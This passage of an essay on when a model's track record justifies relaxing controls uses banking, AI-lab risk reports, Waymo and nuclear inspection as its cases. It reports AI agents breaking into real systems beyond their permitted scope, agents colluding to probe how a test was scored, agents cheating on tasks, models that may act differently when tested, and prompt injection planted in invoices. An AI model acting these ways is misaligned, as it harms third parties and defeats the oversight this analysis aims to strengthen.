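4. Opus 4.6 is similar to Opus 4.5 in its training and abilities, so it is very unlikely to have such goals either.

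The fourth step resembles the EU Code's comparison with a safe reference model. The second depends on how well people would notice trouble. Anthropic reports that an automated supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude produced for most employees. It flagged about 10,000 cases a week, and a second model filtered out common false alarms. A researcher read about 20 transcripts a week, along with summaries of the flagged cases. In one test, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks, but Anthropic had not tested the filter, so it did not know what share of real attacks would have reached the researcher.

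Anthropic acknowledges that the argument can't show that all its future models will be safe, because it works only if the earlier model had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and gave no significant warning signs although many people were looking. It also acknowledges that someone could change a model's behaviour by poisoning its training data, even if everything else stayed the same. A model could in principle behave well for months to avoid detection, though Anthropic thinks this very unlikely without earlier, clumsier failures.

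The section is only one part of a larger case. Anthropic also argues that its tests found no dangerous goals in Opus 4.6, that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests, and that it has limited ability to carry out long, secret plans.

Experience with Opus 4.5 also supports some of these other arguments. Anthropic trusted its tests partly because earlier models had behaved much the same in use as in testing. It also used Opus 4.5 and older models to run and score some of the tests on Opus 4.6. It trusted these evaluators mainly because people had spent dozens of hours reviewing their output, but also because Opus 4.5 had behaved as expected in use. If Opus 4.5's record was misleading, several parts of the case would weaken together. ProSight's scorecard has a similar problem when the same eight years lower a credit model's score on three lines.

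Unlike the credit model's owner, Anthropic also wrote down what would make its case lapse. One condition is a new model trained with at least five times as much reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Another is an improvement in reasoning equal to at least three months of progress at the pace of early 2025. A third is a new use that carries one of the risks and that fewer than 25 technical staff can observe.

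Anthropic (2025) relied less on experience in its pilot report on an older model, Claude Opus 4. It drew on similar earlier models but left out most of the evidence from after Opus 4's release, so that it could easily apply the same analysis to later models. It then listed the conditions a later model would have to meet, which Claude Opus 4.1 met but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Leaving out evidence is a drawback, but a case built this way can be ready on the day a new model is released, before it has a public record.

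### What a few quiet weeks were worth

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the Opus 4.6 report. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis. It mainly disagreed about how reliably the tests would catch bad behaviour, because a model may act differently when it can tell it is being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

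METR said that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of what it could do.

How much a model's first weeks without an incident should lower its risk rating depends on how likely a dangerous model is to cause a visible incident that early. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 2% chance that a model has dangerous goals. If such a model would have a 50% chance of causing a visible incident in its first weeks, seeing none lowers the reviewer's estimate to about 1%. If the chance would be only 10%, the estimate falls to 1.8%.

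The same weeks of use are better evidence about ability, because many people try to get impressive results from a new model and like to publish them. If Opus 4.6 had been far more capable than its tests suggested, someone would probably have shown it within days.

### An incident that was already in the record

The record looked cleaner than it was. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The company found three of them when it searched about 141,000 test transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet. In August, while preparing material for METR, it found some transcripts the search had missed, which included a fourth case from January 2026 involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

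The incident had therefore happened before Anthropic published its February report and before METR was reassured by the uneventful weeks, but no one noticed it for about seven months.

The incident does not refute the argument from earlier models. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's argument was about lasting harmful goals, and an attack on what the instructions described as a practice target is weak evidence of those. But the argument also assumed that people would notice warning signs, and here they missed a serious event despite having complete transcripts. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this objection in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noting that Anthropic relies on its monitoring to reveal models that misbehave badly but found the break-ins only through a large search after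 trouble at a competitor, OpenAI.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is much better evidence than the earlier lack of reports, because it came from a deliberate search. But there were far fewer than 481 million opportunities for a break-in, since most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access. The reviewer was also a Claude model, so it may share blind spots with the models it was checking.

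All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are not independent failures. The partner's mistake created the same opportunity each time, and fixing it would probably have prevented all four. The shared cause makes the record look better than four separate failures would, but the record also looks worse because nobody knows how many similar mistakes other partners' tests contain.

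The conditions of use also mattered a great deal. In the first search, Anthropic found one break-in per 47,000 transcripts. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a later model, Claude Mythos 5, on security tasks with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond its permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, and affected real people and organisations. The models, tasks and definitions differed, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but anyone who had expected the first rate to hold in the second setting would have been wrong by a factor of thousands.

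People also disagreed about how to describe these events. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as resulting from the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from that description. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, accepted that it could have handled the letter better. The misconfiguration explanation may well be accurate, but Tinsley and colleagues' experiments suggest that readers learn less from a near miss when a report doesn't stress how close the harm came, and it is easy to treat a configuration mistake as a problem already solved.

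A record with few reported incidents can also mislead people about which controls were working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports on a gap that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anyone who credited the filters with keeping those chats safe would have been wrong, because the filters were off. Concluding that the filters are unnecessary would be just as weak, because contractors working for an AI company are not a representative sample of people who might want a biological weapon.

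### What Anthropic concluded by August

In an April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called it significantly more capable than any earlier model and said that people used it more autonomously. Mowshowitz puts the improvement over Opus 4.6 at several release cycles' worth. The February argument assumed that the earlier model was not dramatically less capable than the new one. Within two months, it was doubtful whether Opus 4.6 still met that condition.

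Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. It keeps the argument from earlier models, mainly to support the claim that the new models are very unlikely to have severe, unknown faults that appear across a wide range of situations. Anthropic also uses experience to support the claim that expected harm is low from unknown faults that appear only in particular circumstances, but it is less confident in this claim. The report lists as a limitation that a model's abilities or tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

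The August version also makes more explicit the assumption that the models have little ability to undermine oversight unnoticed. The absence of visible misbehaviour is good evidence that there is little misbehaviour if this assumption is true, but very weak evidence otherwise. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the assumption were false.

In February, Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from sabotage as very low. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the corresponding risk to low. In its later assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after the incidents in security tests, so another half a year of experience had made the company less sure of its earlier estimate.

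Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability. Long experience with a test is of little use once every new model gets nearly full marks.

Outside reviewers broadly accepted the low rating, but not all the reasoning behind it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. That section concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings"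 section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it asked for no redactions. The review is useful, but it could not reveal an incident that the company had overlooked.

METR had been harsher about the February report's treatment of automated research, which relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) finds that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers about such things.

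According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic also paused higher-risk training tasks on unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents, added a monitor to those tasks, and extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents. Some of the riskiest tasks stayed paused until someone could review them by hand.

### Whether a model class is a stable unit

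The bank's committee knows what the term "gradient boosting" covers. The method hardly changes from year to year, although the bank's data and customers do. "Large language model" is a much looser category, and so is the name of a product family.

The security start-up Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, puts AI agents through 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat on the task. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A bank might use the first model for a year, find it reasonably honest, and then switch to the second, with its inventory listing both simply as "Gemini". If both models behaved as they did in the tests, the bank should expect about 630 cases of cheating per 1,000 similar tasks after the switch, compared with 80 before.

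The scenarios are artificial, and ordinary office work probably offers fewer temptations to cheat, so the real difference could be much smaller. The two models also belong to different generations, but a committee that lowers the rating of a whole product family makes the same comparison without testing it.

A developer's reputation is also not enough to judge a system's risk. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in the tracker, at 0.8%, months after the company's agents caused some of the year's most serious incidents. OpenAI may have learned from those incidents, or the tracker may measure a different kind of fault.

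The class also changes quickly. METR measures a model's abilities by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, where length is how long a task takes a skilled person. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, based mostly on software tasks. At that pace, it would grow about tenfold in a year and a thousandfold in three years.

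The owner of the credit model wants to wait three years between validations. Over the same period, language models could go from drafting a paragraph to carrying out months of work alone. Even if the chance of an error on each step stayed the same, the later model would take far more steps before anyone looked at the result. Most of the bank's experience would come from jobs in which a person soon saw each answer.

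### OpenAI's agents and the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. METR's August investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been in contact, and that about 700 of them had joined in the break-in. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

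Even if thousands of agents had each completed similar tests alone without serious trouble before July, that record would have been weak evidence of what a large group would do. The agents could affect each other, so their tests could not be treated as independent trials of the group's behavior. Butler and Finelli made a similar point in 1993 about backup programs that fail together.

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent breached an Australian government health portal in June, and the government did not hear about it until September. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes another incident that OpenAI seems to have known about for months before it became public. A customer who reviewed the public record at the end of June would therefore probably have found far fewer problems than had already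 occurred.

This matters for a bank that buys its models, because it sees only what the supplier has noticed and chosen to publish. Months without incidents at the bank may be informative about its own use, but months without reported incidents from the supplier partly reflect how fast the supplier investigates and how much it discloses. A company that publishes 19 cases can also look worse than a competitor that found as many and published none.

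The 19 incidents don't show how often AI agents misbehave, because nobody has published the total number of agent runs in which something similar could have happened. Most occurred within a few months, and they may share causes that OpenAI has since fixed. But they do show that calm until spring 2026 was poor evidence of what would happen that summer, when agents were more capable and companies gave them more to do.

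### How experienced users supervise agents

People also change how they use AI agents as they gain experience. Anthropic examined this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of how people use its products, including the coding agent Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before actions such as editing a file or running a command, but users can turn on automatic approval.

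New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Taken alone, this increase looks like habituation.

But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about ten sessions stopped it in around 5% of turns, and the most experienced in around 9%. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.) Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step before the agent takes it, so they have less reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong.

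Supervision may well improve when people stop approving each command, because that approval is often a weak check. In its February report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that its staff's reviews of unusual commands seemed weak even against simple attempts to disguise a harmful command. It thought this was probably because reviewers almost never found anything malicious and so were not very cautious. Most users also approved code changes and simple commands automatically. People who click "approve" without reading lose little by giving it up, and they may have more attention left for watching what the agent is doing.

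The study can't settle the question, though, because it counts interruptions, not the mistakes people caught or missed. Experienced users may interrupt more often because they give the agent harder work or have become impatient. People who reached 750 sessions are also a selected group, since those who had a bad experience early on may have left. And watching helps only with mistakes a person can see in time, so skill at interrupting would make no difference if an agent deleted a customer database in its first second.

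Evidence from Claude Code also suggests that users' trust grew separately from the models' abilities. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The increase was fairly smooth across model releases. If users had been responding only to better models, these stretches should have jumped in length with each release. Some of the increase could reflect more ambitious projects, but people were probably also giving the same model more freedom as they got used to it.

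A bank could distinguish the two explanations by comparing new and experienced staff on sessions that contain a known mistake. If experienced staff stop the agent sooner, they have learned to supervise it. If they interrupt more often but miss the mistake as often as new staff do, their extra interruptions don't make the bank safer.

### When nobody has attacked yet

Attackers pose a separate problem, because a system can have a serious weakness for years before anyone has a reason to exploit it. The security researcher Johann Rehberger made this argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (December 2025), which applies Vaughan's account of the Challenger decision to companies that build and use AI agents.

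Rehberger's main example is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an AI agent will read. The agent may then follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Developers have reduced the problem but not removed it, so a careful company should limit what the agent can do and treat its output as untrustworthy. Rehberger argues that companies instead mistake the absence of a successful attack for security and gradually remove the limits. Some do this while warning customers in their own documentation that the weakness exists.

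A bank's record with an AI agent shows how well the agent resists attack only if someone has tried to attack it. Suppose a bank uses an agent to sort supplier invoices, and for two years no invoice has contained hidden instructions. Its staff have learned that the agent can read ordinary invoices, but not what it would do with a hostile one. The bank might then let the agent approve payments too because of its good record, which would give criminals much more to gain from attacking it.

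Rehberger argues from examples and does not measure how often companies relax controls in this way or how much harm has followed. Some companies may have removed a limit because they had replaced it with a better one. An absence of successful attacks can also be real evidence if many capable people have tried, for example because the company pays outsiders who find a weakness. The company can then count attempts as well as successes, which it cannot do after two years with no known attempts.

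### What Waymo's cars have shown

Waymo's self-driving taxis are the best example of a track record that supports a conclusion. The company carries paying passengers in several US cities in cars with no driver. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared its crash rates with those of human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

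The researchers counted Waymo's crashes over all 56.7 million of its driverless miles through January 2025, using reports that a US regulator requires companies to file. They estimated how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, on the same types of road and in the same kinds of vehicle. They compared the two counts for crashes with any reported injury, those in which an airbag inflated, and those with a suspected serious injury or a death.

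Waymo's cars did significantly better than human drivers on all three. The largest improvement was at junctions, where they had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles (margin of error 87% to 99%). They also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Kusano and colleagues divided crashes into eleven types and found none in which the cars did significantly worse.

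This record avoids several weaknesses of the credit model's record. The researchers knew how much the system had been used and had a comparison group. The outcomes were common enough to count, and the company had a legal duty to report them. An injury also rarely goes unnoticed, unlike a wrongly refused loan.

Waymo employees wrote the study, although outsiders can check much of the crash data. Human drivers don't report all their minor crashes to the police, so the researchers had to correct for the missing ones, and the size of that correction affects the result. The correction matters less for crashes that set off an airbag, which are harder to leave unreported, and Waymo's cars also did much better than human drivers on those.

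Deaths are much harder to assess. At the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths on average over 56.7 million miles, so they would have a 54% chance of covering that distance without a death. Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires 275 million miles without a death, about five times that distance.

Waymo's fleet has driven much further since, but it is still hard to decide which deaths to count. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in another vehicle. Counting that death against Waymo seems unfair. But if researchers leave out crashes that were someone else's fault, they must do the same for the human drivers they compare Waymo with, and crash databases often don't record fault reliably.

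It is reasonable to expect cars with far fewer serious crashes to kill fewer people too, since braking sooner should prevent both injuries and deaths. But fatal crashes differ from others. For instance, they more often involve high speeds, and Waymo began carrying the public on freeways only in November 2025, after the study's data ended. A software fault that occurs only at 65 miles per hour might never have shown up in the study's 56.7 million miles.

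The study also combines data from many versions of Waymo's software. This is less of a problem for injuries than for deaths, because if a new version were much worse, that should show up in the injury figures fairly soon but would take far longer to show up in the number of deaths.

Some faults do not appear in crash statistics. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly and illegally driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Nobody was hurt, so the incidents did not affect the cars' injury record. The district knew about them because its buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. Waymo recalled the software that December.

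## Criteria for telling understanding from habituation

A model's record can leave out serious faults, as Waymo's crash figures did not show that its cars were passing stopped school buses. Before a bank relaxes the controls on a model, it has to find out what the model's record omits, and whether staff have learned how the model fails or have only stopped worrying about it.

The six criteria below are a proposal for telling understanding from habituation. No supervisor or standards body has issued them as a set, and nobody has measured whether organisations that apply them have fewer failures. Several borrow methods that crime laboratories and manufacturers already use, but there is no agreed method to copy for the most capable AI systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most standards for managing AI risk predate such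 systems, and that there is no stable scientific consensus on managing their risks. Pass marks such as 15 out of 20 are illustrations, and a bank should set its own before testing starts.

### Staff can predict the failures

The most direct test of whether a team understands the model it runs is to have the team predict the model's failures. Someone outside the team runs the model on new cases with known answers and picks ten that it got right and ten that it got wrong. Without being told the split, the team writes down whether it thinks the model got each case right. A team guessing at random would have about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more of the 20 right. The even split matters because, without it, a team could be right 98% of the time about a model with a 2% error rate by always predicting success.

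Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with a language model. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, they asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, whether they would rely on the model for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then taught participants about the model's strengths and weaknesses and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting its failures. But accuracy after teaching could still be as low as 25%, and on questions about moral scenarios it fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied the lessons where they didn't fit. The study was small, used an old model and repeated the same questions, but it suggests that people can learn to predict failures and that a plausible account of a model's weaknesses can also mislead them.

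The team should also write down general patterns of failure. Stringham and colleagues judge a pattern by two figures:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern / all errors

error ratio = errors that fit the pattern / correct answers that fit the pattern

Suppose a model reads 10,000 invoices and gets 200 wrong. One team predicted trouble with handwritten invoices, and the model misread 100 of the 400 handwritten ones. This pattern's coverage is 50% (100 of the 200 errors), and its error ratio is 0.33 (100 wrong to 300 right). Another team predicted trouble with "complicated" invoices, a description that fits 5,000 invoices, including 180 of the errors. Its coverage is 90%, but its error ratio is only 0.04, against 0.02 for all invoices. The second prediction is hard to prove wrong and of little use in deciding which invoices to check.

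A team passes if it does better than chance on new cases and the patterns it describes continue to hold. For the credit model, it should also predict the size of an error, such as defaults among self-employed applicants exceeding the forecast by about three percentage points. A team fails if it can explain errors only after they happen.

### Staff can state the limits and break the model

Rozenblit and Keil's participants believed they understood zippers and locks until they had to explain how they work, so a bank shouldn't accept a team's own rating of its knowledge. The team should submit a written list of the model's limits, then have a week to construct realistic inputs that make the model fail badly, without changing the code. An outside tester should independently try the same task during that week.

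The team passes if it can produce serious failures, if its list already includes those failures and the ones the outsider produced, and if it can make a failure disappear by changing the feature it blames. For example, suppose an analyst blames a failure on the credit model's lack of debt thresholds above 60% of income. The analyst should be able to show that an applicant's score stays the same as debts fall from 90% to 60% of income, and starts to change somewhere below that.

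A team that can't break the model may just not know where to look. The team fails this criterion if an outsider finds a serious weakness that the team did not list.

Nobody can read off a language model's thresholds in this way, but there are other ways to make predictions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates how much tasks demand on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, and uses 16,108 test questions to estimate a model's ability on the same scales. A model at level 2 on a scale will probably fail a task that demands level 4, and should do better on an easier version. The method predicted success on individual tasks better than rival methods did, especially on new kinds of task. But the scales measure ability, so a bank could not use them to predict whether an agent will obey an instruction that a criminal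 has hidden in an invoice.

### The record covers the conditions and the stakes

Before counting the years its credit model has worked well, the bank should write down what would probably cause the failure it fears and how large the loss would be. It should then count how many separate periods in the model's record included that cause. If the cause is a recession, the count may be zero.

The number of periods needed depends on the claim. By the rule of three, a bank would need a record of 150 independent years without a serious failure to show that such failures happen in fewer than 2% of years. No bank has such a record, so banks need other evidence about rare failures, such as losses from older recessions or at other lenders. That evidence also has weaknesses, since other lenders chose their borrowers differently.

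The stakes of past uses must also match those of the proposed use. Eight years of experience with $5,000 loans is weak evidence about $50,000 loans, because different people apply for them and a dishonest broker has more to gain. A model can pass for everyday errors on small loans and fail for everything else, so the committee should record the two results separately. The committee cannot assess a model's record if the owner gives only the number of years or the total number of uses.

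### Someone would have noticed a failure

A bank can measure how many failures its staff would miss by planting errors.

The city of Houston's crime laboratory tests its analysts with made-up cases that have known answers. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality division, which reports directly to senior management, prepares these cases. Its staff invent suspects, copy the usual packaging and paperwork, and submit the requests under real police officers' names. Between 2015 and 2018 they submitted 973 such samples, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests.

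A bank could plant 20 errors a year in the credit model's data, such as a swapped income field or a batch of duplicated applicants. Someone outside the team would keep a list of the errors and remove any that staff missed before they affected a customer. If staff find 18 of the 20, they probably notice between 68% and 99% of errors like these. If they find six, they probably notice between 12% and 54%, and the upper bound on the model's failure rate should be about three times as high as one based on the record alone.

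The count should include inconclusive answers as well as wrong ones. Houston's firearms examiners made no outright errors in 51 planted cases up to June 2021, but they answered "inconclusive" on about 40% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. Bank reviewers could likewise avoid mistakes by marking every difficult item "needs further work".

People can plant only errors they have thought of, so a good result doesn't show that staff would notice a new kind of error. Planting errors also doesn't help with failures that leave no trace, such as refusing a customer who would have repaid. To measure those, the bank could lend to a random sample of applicants the model refused. If it lent $2,000 each to 200 of them and 20% repaid nothing, it would lose $80,000. That is a reasonable price for information about an $800 million portfolio, provided the bank can lend to these people responsibly.

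### Nothing important has changed, or someone has tested the change

The committee checks whether the version, the inputs, the use and the people affected are the same as in the period the record covers. If any of them differs, someone must have tested the difference.

Banks should already have most of this information. OSFI expects them to record a model's version, data sources, approved uses and known limitations in their inventories, and to keep a retired model for a while as a benchmark or fallback. As a simple test, staff can run the old and new versions on the same recent cases and study the ones where the answers differ.

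A better average score is not enough. Zhou and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a language model that scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics test. You can predict very little from that figure about whether the model will solve a particular problem, even a very easy or very hard one. Suppose an old version makes 50 errors on 1,000 invoices and a new one makes 30, only ten of which the old version also made. The new version is clearly better, but staff have never had to deal with two-thirds of its errors.

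Staff also need to assess more than the model itself. Lee and colleagues note that additional training, surrounding software or a new setting can change an AI system's risks. A bank that gives an agent access to its payment system has changed how the agent is used, even if the model is the same.

The committee should fail a model if its supplier can replace it without notice, or if its owner calls a change minor without having tested it. The size of a change matters less than whether anyone has checked its effects.

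### An independent reviewer agrees, and the bank acts on the answer

The people who know a model best often have reasons to want it approved. A reviewer should therefore see the evidence before seeing the rating that the model's owner wants. Similarly, in some firearms cases, managers at the Houston laboratory hide the first examiner's notes and conclusions from the second, as Hundl and colleagues describe. At a bank, the reviewer would write down a rating and the reasons for it before comparing them with the owner's. The reviewer's pay and promotion must not depend on the model staying in use, which rules out a consultant whom the owner chose and may hire again.

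This test requires both agreement and knowledge that can affect decisions. Engineers advised against launching Challenger and quants criticised the copula, but their knowledge did not change the decisions. The Federal Reserve uses the term "effective challenge" for review by independent experts with enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes.

Standing is easy to claim, but the committee can check it fairly easily by looking up what happened to the last ten restrictions that reviewers requested, on any model. The bank passes if it adopted them promptly, or if a named manager refused and gave reasons in writing. It fails if the requests are still open two years later. If a reviewer has never requested a restriction, the question remains undecided, and the committee should ask why.

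### What a pass should change

A good result on one criterion doesn't always make up for a poor result on another. If the bank could not have noticed failures, or if it hasn't tested a change, the record is weak evidence however well staff score on the other criteria. If staff can't predict individual failures but the bank meets the other criteria, it may still reduce its uncertainty about average performance in the conditions it has tested.

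A pass can lower the estimated likelihood of failure or the uncertainty about it, but never the impact.

The bank should also relax one control at a time. If it validates the credit model less often, stops phoning employers and raises the limit for automatic approval in the same quarter, it won't know which change caused a later rise in defaults. Where possible, it should relax the control in half its branches, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest, much as the Swedish mammography researchers did with the second radiologist.

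The bank has to keep the planted errors, random checks and good logs that produce the evidence. Without these controls, it can't tell whether the lower rating is still right. They are tempting to cut because they so often find nothing new.

A lower rating should also expire, perhaps after two years, and return to the old rating unless the owner produces fresh evidence for the lower one. An ordinary review would let a busy committee keep the lower rating by doing nothing.

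Finally, the bank should name in advance the events that restore the old rating immediately. OSFI expects its trigger events to prompt a review. Under a stricter rule, the old controls would return first and the review would follow. For the credit model, the events might include:

- a gap of more than half a percentage point between predicted and actual defaults, measured against the original plan
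- a new version or data source that nobody has tested
- fewer than 15 of 20 planted errors found
- lending above $1 billion, or to a new group of customers
- the departure of the last person who passed the prediction test.

Manufacturers have used rules like these for decades. Under the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), an inspector could switch to reduced inspection after accepting ten batches in a row, if the samples contained few enough defects and production was steady. Inspection returned to normal after a single rejected batch. A supplier whose batches each have a 98% chance of passing has an 82% chance of ten passes in a row, compared with 11% for a supplier whose batches each have an 80% chance.

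The department cancelled that standard in 1995 and pointed buyers to civilian ones, but the current sampling standard from ISO (2026) still has normal, tightened and reduced inspection, with rules for switching between them. Under the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916*, a good run is also not enough, because the government must consider the supplier's quality system satisfactory. The 1989 text warned that its sampling plans were unsuitable for defect rates measured in parts per million.

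### Two ratings side by side

Suppose the bank that owns the credit model has also used a family of language-model agents for 18 months. The agents read suppliers' invoices, match them to orders and prepare payments, and a clerk approves each payment. They have handled 240,000 invoices without a serious loss. The vendor has replaced the underlying model three times, and the fourth version is four months old. The agents' owner wants them to be rated medium risk and to pay invoices under $5,000 without a clerk's approval.

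The bank tests both, with these imaginary results:

| Criterion | Credit model, eight years | Invoice agents, 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting failures | Pass: 16 of 20 cases right | Fail: 16 of 20 for version three, but 11 of 20 for version four |
| Knowing the limits | Pass: the outsider finds nothing that is not on the list | Fail: the outsider's hidden instruction changes a payee's account number |
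| Conditions and stakes | Pass for everyday errors; fail for a recession | Pass for ordinary invoices with a clerk; fail for hostile ones or without a clerk |
| Noticing failures | Pass for data errors (17 of 20 found); fail for wrongly refused customers | Fail: clerks find 9 of 20 |
| Testing changes | Retraining tested; new supplier's income data not tested | Fail: nobody compared versions three and four |
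| Independent review | Agrees on everyday accuracy; would keep the high rating | Would keep the high rating and the clerks |

The credit model's owner has a reasonable case on validation but a poor case for lowering the rating. Even if the evidence persuades the committee to lower the estimated chance of a serious failure from 4% to 3% a year, a possible loss of $40 million would put the expected loss at $1.2 million a year. That is three times what it was at launch, so the rating would stay high. To bring the expected loss back to $400,000, the bank would have to reduce the loans the model covers to about $267 million.

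The committee can still save some work. It first asks staff to check 500 incomes from the new data supplier against payslips. If the incomes are accurate, it allows full validation every two years instead of every year, provided staff compare each retrained version with the previous one. The longer interval expires after the first two-year cycle.

For the agents, the most worrying result is that clerks missed 11 of the 20 planted errors. Clerical approval was supposed to be the main control, but the clerks now seem to have contributed less to the clean record than everyone assumed. The team's predictions also got worse with the new version, which means that much of what staff had learned was about a model they no longer use.

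The committee refuses unsupervised payments. It also limits the agents to suppliers and bank accounts already on file and to $50,000 of payments a day. Ordinary software that the agents can't change enforces these limits. If staff discover any serious error within ten working days, the bank should lose at most $500,000.

With these limits in place, the agents might qualify for a medium rating sooner than the credit model, even though the bank understands them less well, because their losses are much easier to cap. That rating would depend on the limits and not on the 18 months, so the bank would have to restore the high rating if anyone removed the limits.

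### The old failures, judged by what people knew

At the end of 1997, LTCM would have done well on several criteria. Its partners had made good predictions and could name the kind of event that would hurt them most, and market prices revealed losses every day. The fund would have failed on three others. It had traded for less than four years, it had just made an untested change by returning capital to investors, and it had no independent reviewer because its lenders had seen too little of its positions.

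The decision would have been harder a year earlier, and the criteria could have passed a fund that nearly collapsed less than two years later. The fund had not yet returned the capital, and a reviewer willing to count decades of older bond prices as evidence might have passed it. The imitators were already a danger or soon would be, but nobody had a list of their holdings.

The copula would have failed the conditions test when rating agencies moved it from corporate debt to mortgage securities. The quants who used it for corporate debt would probably have passed both tests of understanding, since they knew it underestimated extremes. Their banks would have failed the test of acting on what was known, because years of criticism had changed very little.

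The models that predicted individual mortgage defaults are a harder case. In 2000, a lender could have shown an accurate backtest on thousands of loans, and missed payments are easy to detect. A committee might well have passed such a model for everyday lending just before it began to fail. An expiry date would have limited the damage, because by late 2003, two years of results on loans from 2001 would have shown that the model was predicting too few defaults.

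JPMorgan's new VaR model in January 2012 would have immediately failed the criteria on changes and independent review, even if nobody had found the spreadsheet error. But no criterion helps if managers ignore the result, as JPMorgan's managers ignored other limits that quarter.

Criteria that catch failures everyone has already studied are easy to write. Many sound models from the same years would also have failed the criteria because their records didn't include a crisis, and nobody knows how many. Several banks could run a fairer test by scoring their current models, sealing the results, and comparing them with the models' failures five or ten years later.

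### Whether anything would ever pass

The nuclear industry is a counterexample to the first objection, that no team could meet all these criteria and so controls would only ever get tighter. A reactor's containment is meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident, and US operators originally had to test the whole structure for leaks three times every ten years. In 1995 the regulator, the NRC, allowed longer intervals for plants with good results. Butler (2007), writing for the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, submitted a revised guideline that extended the maximum interval to 15 years.

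To qualify for the 15-year interval, a plant needs two consecutive successful tests, extra inspections and its own risk assessment. If it fails a later test, the operator has to find and correct the cause, pass another test before restarting the reactor, and pass again within 48 months. The plant may return to the 15-year interval only after completing all of these steps. The NRC has since endorsed a later version of the guideline with the same maximum interval.

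The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness Assessment of Option B of Appendix J* reviewed the change in 2003, when the maximum was still ten years. It found lower costs, less radiation exposure for workers and no loss of safety. It also acknowledged that the safety finding relied on risk models and very limited failure data, and that operators would probably take longer to discover a damaged containment.

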